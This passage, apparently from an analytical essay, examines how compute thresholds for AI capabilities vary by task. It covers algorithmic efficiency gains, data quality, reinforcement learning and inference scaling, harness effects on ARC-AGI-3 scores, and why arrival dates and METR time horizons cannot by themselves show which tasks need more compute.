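Gundlach and colleagues tested whether one multiplier works at every scale. They trained small language models on web text and compared three designs: an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer that reversed four improvements made since 2017. LSTMs are a type of network that was common before the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

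The team first changed one component of the modern Transformer at a time. Each improvement saved less than half the compute. For example, a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold efficiency gain, and a better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the switch from the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold total, but the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM when the team compared them directly. The components work best with each other, so an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern design than it did in the design it came from.

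The gain of 7.9 applied only at one level of performance. At a lower loss, which took more compute to reach, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. The fitted curves show why. Loss above the unpredictable minimum fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Transformer}}} \propto C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C_{\text{Transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

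so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes the gap about 2.4 times wider. The retro Transformer had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern one, so the improvements since 2017 save a similar proportion of compute at any scale.

Larger models also gain more from switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's on how to divide compute between parameters and data. Taking Hoffmann's law as correct, Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives a gain of 1.8 times at 10²¹ FLOPs, 7 times at 10²³ and 46 times at 10²⁵. These figures assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's advice exactly, and it is unclear how many did.

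The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352× | 72% |
| Hoffmann's division of compute | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at all scales | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The last group includes a factor of two, taken from earlier studies, for mixture-of-experts models. The total is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 loss estimate for the same period. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same changes might give only about a 20-fold gain. Most of the measured progress may therefore have come from developers applying more compute to two old ideas, and only a little from the many later improvements.

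The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train by the 6ND formula, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curve still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning at each size. The evidence that the gap widens is much stronger than the evidence for its size at 10²² FLOPs. As described earlier, Chen's team also found newer designs whose advantage grew with compute.

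If efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year but no new ideas. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

A better architecture can also change the ratio between the amounts of compute two tasks require. If models pass each task at a fixed loss, and an LSTM needs 1,000 times as much compute for the second task as for the first, the fitted exponents imply that a Transformer needs only about 145 times as much.

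Large gains that appear only at large scale are also harder to discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A method that looks useless in small experiments could later greatly reduce the compute required for a capability thought to need a lot of it.

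### Better data and gains on particular tasks

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data, as Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, although he sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more. According to Epoch AI's summary of his argument, developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text, chosen to suit the tasks they care about.

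Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs from GPT-2 to the recent open model OLMo-2, and datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to choose pages likely to improve a model's performance. The results seem to show that most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from data, but Patel and Han call that interpretation naive.

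Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets themselves but cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The researchers who made that comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. A gain of that size would explain part of the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' total and the 2024 estimate, but it is far smaller than the factor of 22,000.

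Training a small model on a larger one's outputs, known as distillation, can save more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger BERT model's performance using about 3 per cent of its training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT needed. As Epoch AI notes, distillation therefore reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't let a developer reach a new one with the same amount.

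Data chosen for one task may do little for another. For example, the Apple team's mixture with added code and maths had a compute-equivalent gain over plain web text of more than 40 on a programming test, but probably far less on common sense.

A single efficiency multiplier hides differences between task types. For example, if a hypothetical training recipe made compute 50 times more effective for coding but only 2 times more effective for summarising, the average gain, calculated as a geometric mean, would be 10.

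| | Coding | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with the old recipe (FLOPs) | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| Gain from the new recipe | 50× | 2× |
| Threshold with the new recipe (FLOPs) | 2 × 10²² | 5 × 10²² |
| New threshold in effective compute, using the average gain | 2 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²³ |

With the old recipe, coding needs ten times as much compute as summarising, but with the new one it needs less than half as much. Effective compute is meant to correct for the change of recipe, so the last row should match the first. Because the correction uses an average gain, the last row is five times too low for coding and five times too high for summarising.

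Published estimates of efficiency gains also vary by domain, though they come from different methods and periods. Ho and colleagues (2024) report in their review of earlier work that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months. A later study of image classification found a halving time of nine months. In reinforcement learning, the amount of experience needed to master games and simulated physical tasks halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the pass mark.

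For post-training, Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues, made before reasoning models, that individual methods usually gave gains of a factor of 5 to 30. A 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly a factor of 10 on the science benchmark GPQA and the maths benchmark MATH. Ruan's fitted curves imply a larger gain, a factor of 46 on school maths, from prompting alone, when models are asked to reason step by step.

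Efficiency may have improved more slowly for general knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU. From such comparisons, Epoch AI estimates an efficiency gain of two to five times a year on that test. None of these estimates gives a separate rate for coding or agentic work, where forecasters most need one. Applying a multiplier measured on loss to either means assuming that the compute needed for the task has fallen as fast as the compute needed to predict text.

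### Why effective compute cannot rank benchmarks by itself

The difficulties in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* look like an answer to the question of which tasks need more compute. A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals D_b. For two benchmarks, the ratio of effective compute at that score is therefore

$$\frac{F_2}{F_1} = e^{(D_2 - D_1)/k}$$

With k at 0.168, a benchmark one unit more difficult needs about 385 times as much effective compute.

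This reasoning is circular. The team calculated the difficulties from benchmark scores, without using any model's training compute. A benchmark gets a high difficulty because models of a given general capability do badly on it, and the formula converts that difficulty into a large number of FLOPs. The claim that the benchmark needs 385 times as much effective compute therefore only restates, in other units, that models do worse on it. The same scores could result from a lack of compute, of suitable data or of interest among developers.

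Suppose no developer has trained a model to use accounting software, so even the best models fail a test of this skill. The fit gives the test a high difficulty, and the formula implies that passing it takes thousands of times more effective compute. A developer then collects a few thousand worked examples, and its next model passes with the same number of FLOPs as its previous one. Something like this may have happened in maths, where scores rose sharply among open models with the same pre-training compute.

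The constant k comes from measured FLOPs, but the reasoning is still circular. k describes how average capability rises with compute in three Llama families, and the formula applies that one value to every benchmark. If coding improved twice as much as common sense with each tenfold increase in compute, a single k could not show the difference.

The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also probably too high. Few models do well on them, so most scores come from the flat lower end of the S-shaped curve, where it is hard to tell how far a model is from succeeding. The conversion from difficulty to effective compute is exponential, so if D_b is too high by 0.3, the formula overstates the effective compute needed by a factor of about six.

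A single capability number also misses some differences between developers. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Calculating effective compute separately from each benchmark would therefore give Claude a higher figure for coding than for images, even though Anthropic trained each model only once.

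The index is still useful for comparing models and tracking overall progress. Across models that METR has tested, capability explains 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the task length they can complete, partly because both rise over time. Researchers who want to find out whether one task needs more compute than another need a measure of efficiency that doesn't come from the scores they want to explain. Loss is one option, but an efficiency gain measured by loss may not apply equally to both tasks. Researchers can instead compare thresholds in actual FLOPs from controlled training runs, and repeat the runs with a second recipe to see whether the order of the tasks changes.

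## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

Pre-training accounts for a smaller share of a system's total compute as developers use more for reinforcement learning and inference. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

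A fuller account of a system's compute has two parts:

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND + C_{\text{RL}}, \qquad C_{\text{answer}} \approx 2NT$$

C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and T is the number of tokens the model processes to produce an answer, including any attempts it discards. A model the size of the largest Llama 3 uses about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to process 10 million tokens for one task. Nearly 5 million such tasks would use as much compute as pre-training did. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), inference often uses substantially more compute than training over the life of a leading model.

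More inference compute can make up for less training, so the minimum training compute needed to reach a capability's pass mark depends on how much inference compute is used.

### Training and search in a board game

Board games are the simplest example of this exchange. Jones (2021) studied Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He used AlphaZero, which trains a neural network by having it play against itself. When choosing a move, the program also searches possible continuations, and each position it examines is called a node. Searching more nodes makes it play better without further training.

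Jones found that, for a fixed amount of compute, performance falls predictably as the board gets larger, so larger boards need more compute to reach a given level of performance. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that skill rises with the logarithm of training compute at the same rate on every board size. Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

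Jones also measured how training trades against search. Ten times the training compute replaces about 15 times the search compute, so for a fixed level of skill

$$C_{\text{search}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}$$

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyzes his data and estimates that each node takes about 4.12 million FLOPs for one of his networks. If the network stays the same size, the exchange starting from a 64-node search is as follows.

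| Training compute, relative to start | Search compute per move (FLOPs) | Nodes searched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 64 |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10⁷ | About 4 |
| 34 | 4.1 × 10⁶ | 1 |

The exchange stops at one node because there is no search left to remove.

The combination of training and per-move compute that uses the least in total depends on how much people use the program. Suppose the original version took 10¹⁵ FLOPs to train. Ten times the training takes an extra 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and reduces the compute for each move by about 2.5 × 10⁸ FLOPs, so it lowers the total after about 37 million moves.

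### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Language models can also use extra compute when answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy on the AIME maths competition rose with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and for answering in the other.

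A model can use inference compute to reason for longer or to make several separate attempts. Researchers measure the benefit of separate attempts with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 5 per cent, this rises to 40 per cent for 10 attempts and 99 per cent for 100.

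Krajewski and colleagues extended their direct law to include repeated attempts at programming problems:

$$\log(-\log Q) = \log A + \alpha\log C + \beta\log k + \delta\log C\,\log k$$

Q is now pass@k, and every other letter except C and k is a fitted constant. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute. On HumanEval, extra attempts helped models with more training more. Predictions for more training compute or more attempts than the fit used were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Unlike in Hex, training and inference compute do not trade off at a fixed rate, even on this one test.

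Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user also has to know which attempt is right. For programming problems, running tests can often identify a working answer. The table compares two checkers in an invented case where each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right and the system submits the first answer its checker accepts. Both checkers accept every correct answer.

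| Maximum attempts | Checker rejects all wrong answers | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% |

With the weaker checker, success never goes above 51 per cent, however many attempts the model makes, because about half of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. Someone who saw only the flat curve might wrongly conclude that the model had reached the limit of its ability.

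Without a checker, the system can choose the most common answer among its attempts. This helps when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the correct answer appears 5 per cent of the time and one wrong answer appears 20 per cent of the time, more attempts make the system more likely to choose that wrong answer.

Repeated attempts do little to help a model recall a fact it never stored. A model that guesses a person's birthday at random has a 94 per cent chance of naming the right day at least once in 1,024 attempts, but nothing in its answers shows which day is right. Pass@k can therefore make a model look knowledgeable when it is only guessing. If the model has stored the fact but doesn't always retrieve it, several attempts and a majority vote may help.

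In open-ended writing, a model can use more compute to write more drafts, but the improvement depends on how well a person or program can choose between them. People may disagree about which draft is best.

### What reinforcement learning buys

Reinforcement learning usually depends on a checker too. In a common method, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem because there are no better or worse attempts to compare.

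Harder tasks would need more compute for one reason in particular: a group of attempts is less likely to include any successes. If a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, 16 attempts have an 81 per cent chance of including both successes and failures. The chance falls to 15 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent, and to 1.6 per cent at a success rate of 0.1 per cent. At the lowest rate, nearly all the compute goes to groups of attempts that all fail, and the model learns nothing from them.

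Better pre-training can raise the initial success rate. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained small language models on records of human games, trained them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move in the solution.

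With a small total compute budget, spending almost everything on pre-training gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose, from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. Models with more pre-training also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and this gain rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on maths.

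The best division of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning also depended on whether models had one attempt at each puzzle or 16. Reinforcement learning clearly improved success on a single attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the share of puzzles they could solve at least once in 16 attempts. More pre-training often raised that share more.

To predict the results of longer reinforcement learning runs, Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve:

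$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the success rate, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, and C now stands for reinforcement learning compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This curve separates a task's slope from its ceiling, which the basic direct law for pre-training could not do.

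In their longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, close to where the model levelled off. A power law fitted to the same data predicted 100 per cent. B was 1.7, so moving from half of the total gain to 90 per cent of it took about 3.6 times the compute. Reaching 99 per cent of the gain would take another fourfold increase.

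The ceiling depended on the training method and the model. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent in one comparison, although it made little difference once the team combined its best settings. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning has reached its limit on a task.

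### Whether the slopes differ between domains

Researchers have rarely compared reinforcement learning curves across task types. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on maths and code together and found parallel trends in the two domains, a result they call preliminary. They tested it on held-out problems from the same collections as its training data, so the result doesn't show how quickly other skills improve.

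In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and another on maths and code, fitted curves to scores from the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The curves predicted later maths scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Some scores rose and fell too irregularly during training for a fitted slope to be informative.

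The most controlled comparison uses artificial logic problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, gave models a set of facts and rules, such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and asked which of several conclusions followed. They varied the depth of the proof and the kinds of rule it used, then counted the training steps needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy:

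$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

The number of steps, T, grew with the depth of the proof, D, as T ∝ D^γ, where γ depends on the logic. With only "if–then" rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of steps. When the problems also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", γ was 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as many steps.

This is direct evidence that the compute threshold rises faster for some kinds of reasoning than for others. It also suggests that longer chains of reasoning remain learnable, since the number of training steps grew only as a power of depth over the depths tested. However, counting steps may understate the difference in FLOPs if deeper problems also require longer answers. Training was more efficient with a carefully ordered series of easier and harder problems, so these thresholds also depend on the training recipe.

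Evidence on agentic tasks is thinner. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how developers should expand different parts of their training as the budget grows. The exponent for the variety of training environments was 0.34 for maths and code, 0.31 for software engineering, and 0.36 for web tasks. Because these values are similar, the same way of dividing a budget may suit all three domains, but they don't show that scores improve at the same rate.

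These results are also hard to combine because Khatri's and Cheng's teams measure compute in GPU-hours, Wang's in training steps, and Shen's in FLOPs. The units can be converted given enough detail. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8N FLOPs in total. In the first 200 steps of Cheng's main runs, the model made about 1.6 million attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each, which by this formula took at most about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

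### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, extra attempts could substitute for some of the training. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In most cases, especially in maths, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on one attempt but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024. A developer who could run that many attempts and recognise a correct answer might do better on those tests without reinforcement learning.

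On BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved, training on maths raised success on one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Whether the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose or fell also depended on the training data. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, adding code to the maths training problems reversed the change.

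Cheng and colleagues attribute these results to changes in how often the model chooses each strategy. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in a set of attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or just too rare to show up in 16 attempts. In the team's theory, training can widen the range of problems solved just by making rare strategies more common, or narrow it just by making them rarer.

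### Performance at different token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute, known as AISI, has measured how agents' performance changes with the number of tokens they can use. In its cybersecurity evaluations, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget:

$$S(T) \approx S_0 + g\,\log_2(T/T_0)$$

S₀ is the success rate at a starting budget T₀, and g is the gain from each doubling. If g is 5 percentage points, for example, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds about 17 points, and raising it to a billion adds about another 17. The line cannot continue forever because the success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

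AISI also tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated cyberattacks. AISI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau. Newer models did better with the same budget. On a 32-step attack, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

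The gains vary by task. When AISI increased the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on two software engineering benchmarks rose by about 25 per cent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of maths and academic knowledge, it rose by about 22 per cent with a budget of up to 5 million tokens. If both improvements followed the logarithmic pattern, performance on the academic test rose slightly more with each doubling of the budget.

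Every model plateaued within the standard budget on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI found that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is missing or delayed. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that an outside checker isn't always necessary, perhaps because a model can sometimes find mistakes by reworking a problem.

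AISI also compared the number of tokens agents used with the time the same tasks take skilled people, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. If a week is 40 working hours, these figures imply that tokens rise with human time to the power of about 1.8, so doubling the length of a task would more than triple the tokens. The figures are too rough to determine the exponent precisely, but they suggest that longer tasks use more tokens per hour of human work.

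A fixed token budget makes long tasks look harder relative to short ones. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when estimating the length of tasks they can complete. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon from its current tasks. The estimates are useful for comparing models under the same limit, but they understate what the models can do with more tokens.

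### Two scores for one model

A token budget does not specify how a system uses its tokens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores that OpenAI's model received on the same day in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness, the software that connects a model to its task, and 99.9 per cent with another.

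The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a larger inference budget cannot explain it.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That was 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. On the 167 cases that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter. Preserving earlier reasoning presumably saved the model from working out the same things again.

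At a pass mark of 80 per cent, the same trained model passes with one harness and fails with the other. Mixing harnesses can also exaggerate progress between models. Some comparisons set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol also scored higher with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

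### What to report with a threshold

For a current system, a report might contain details like these, which are invented.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and pass mark | 50% of a named set of programming problems |
| Pre-training | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| Reinforcement learning | 10²³ FLOPs on maths and code, including failed attempts |
| Inference | Up to 8 attempts of 200,000 tokens each |
| Choice of answer | First program to pass the tests supplied with the problem |
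| Final marking | Separate tests that the system cannot see |
| Harness | Runs code and keeps earlier reasoning |
| Effect of more inference | Score still rising at the largest budget tested |

The report should also give scores at several inference budgets. If programming improves with extra attempts and factual recall doesn't, programming could need more training compute than recall when a system gets one attempt, but less when it gets a hundred.

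## Whether arrival dates can separate harder from later

Developers of leading systems rarely publish details like these. For most tasks, outsiders know only the arrival date, which is when a released system first passed a stated score. A simple model of progress shows why a late date does not prove that a task needs more compute.

### One date and three unknowns

Let C(t) be the training compute of the leading model at date t, and let Eᵢ(t) be the efficiency of current methods on task i, relative to a reference method. If Tᵢ is the threshold compute with the reference method, the model passes the task when

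$$\log C(t) + \log E_i(t) \geq \log T_i$$

Suppose that compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency on the task by a factor of hᵢ. Counting in years from date zero, the task's arrival date is

$$t_i = \frac{\log T_i - \log C(0) - \log E_i(0)}{\log g + \log h_i}$$

Even if the compute of every leading model were known, a capability's arrival date would give only one equation with three unknowns: the threshold, the starting efficiency and the rate at which efficiency improves.

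In an invented example, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Models pass task B two years after task A. Effective compute grows 225-fold in those two years, so task B might need 225 times as much effective compute as task A. The table gives other explanations that fit the same two dates.

| Explanation | Threshold for B, relative to A | Efficiency on B at date zero, relative to A | Yearly efficiency gain on B |
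|---|---|---|---|
| B needs more compute | 225 | 1 | 3× |
| B needs more compute, and its methods do not improve | 25 | 1 | None |
| B needs no more compute, but its methods start out worse | 1 | 1/225 | 3× |
| B needs no more compute, but its training data comes two years late | 1 | Almost zero | A jump when the data arrives |

Extra dates for the same task do not solve the problem. Researchers could record when models first passed 60, 70 and 80 per cent, but each pass mark has its own compute threshold, so each new date adds another unknown. Dates are also imprecise. If developers release a leading model every six months, effective compute grows almost fourfold between releases, and the task could have become feasible at any point in between.

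Training compute figures would help show how fast efficiency on a task improves. Researchers could look for the smallest training budget with which a model passes the task in each year. If that budget fell from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOPs in a year, efficiency on that task rose tenfold. But the smallest budget equals Tᵢ divided by Eᵢ, so a large budget could still reflect either a high threshold or an inefficient method. Separating the two explanations requires a reference method that treats both tasks alike, with equally suitable training data for each.

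The model is also too simple. Gundlach and colleagues found that some efficiency gains depend on scale, which would make E vary with compute as well as time. The implied factor depends on the assumed growth rates too. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, as they report for notable models, the same two-year delay would imply a factor of about 150 instead of 225.

Programs became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) attributes Go's later date to its having many more possible positions than chess. Go's greater difficulty is probably a good explanation, but computers and learning methods also improved greatly in the 19 years between the two.

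### Time horizons by domain

METR used published scores on nine benchmarks to compare progress across types of task. Its measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long a person would take. The basic formula is

$$P = \sigma\left(\beta \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right)$$

P is the chance of success, h is the system's time horizon, t is the length of the task and σ is again an S-shaped function. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. β averages about 0.6 on METR's own software tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that value, a system would succeed on 23 per cent of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

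Leading models in 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, maths contests and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons in computer use, where agents operate websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings at four months each, so computer use was nearly two years behind. This real delay has the same ambiguity as the one in the invented example. Using a screen might need far more compute than solving written problems. But OSWorld, which introduced a test of everyday computer tasks, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75 per cent of the failures examined. Training on examples of clicking might fix that without a larger model.

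METR notes that clicking might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text. Tasks on OSWorld are short. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives a median time of about 112 seconds for people, who succeeded on about 73 per cent of the tasks. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40 per cent.

The size of the lag is also uncertain. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed β was 0.6. Suppose every task takes two minutes and a system solves 20 per cent of them. Its estimated horizon is 5 seconds if β is 0.3, 24 seconds if β is 0.6 and 54 seconds if β is 1.2. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 11, or about 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

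Self-driving was the slowest domain. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, using reports of how far cars travelled before the driver had to take over. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year in every domain, each doubling of the horizon would take about 2.5 times as much effective compute in software and about 90 times as much in self-driving.

I doubt that the calculation's result reflects a real difference, because it assumes that Tesla's training compute grew as fast as that of language model developers, and METR's data does not show whether it did. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the arrival date of self-driving depends heavily on which company's cars researchers count. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, although METR finds that claim hard to interpret.

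A time horizon makes little sense in some domains. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so a video's length only weakly predicts how hard it is. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price was not significantly related to how often OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

METR also warns that the tasks with benchmarks may not be representative. Researchers prefer tests that are cheap to run and score, and developers can use reinforcement learning to improve on such tasks. Researchers may also create benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. A record of arrival dates could therefore miss most of the tasks on which progress is slow.

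### Newer results

METR still expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks new systems. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. The full title of the resulting report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

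Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. It reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

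This pattern could support either explanation. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction, than to coding and maths. Under Cotra's theory of effective horizon length, slow feedback makes training take more compute. The pattern could also mean that developers have not yet found a good training signal for judgement, and that judgement will improve quickly when they do.

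*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests professional work in eleven domains, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and reports a best score of 12 per cent. A Turkish news report, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, attributes that score to Claude Opus 5.5. Each task has an eight-hour limit. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

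The zero scores in law and finance don't show that these domains need the most compute. A score of zero gives no slope or threshold, and shows only that current systems fall short for some reason. In other domains, the test's creators think that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters were active, Astra moves from third place to first. If a developer blocks a task, the task's arrival date may not show what the model could do.

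Scores on the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 have risen very quickly. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published its pre-release evaluation of Sol in June 2026, and Astra launched in September. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra beat the human standard for efficient play on 96 per cent of levels with the Provider Adapter harness. Progress on AISI's 32-step cyberattack was slower, at about eight extra steps over a year and a half of model releases.

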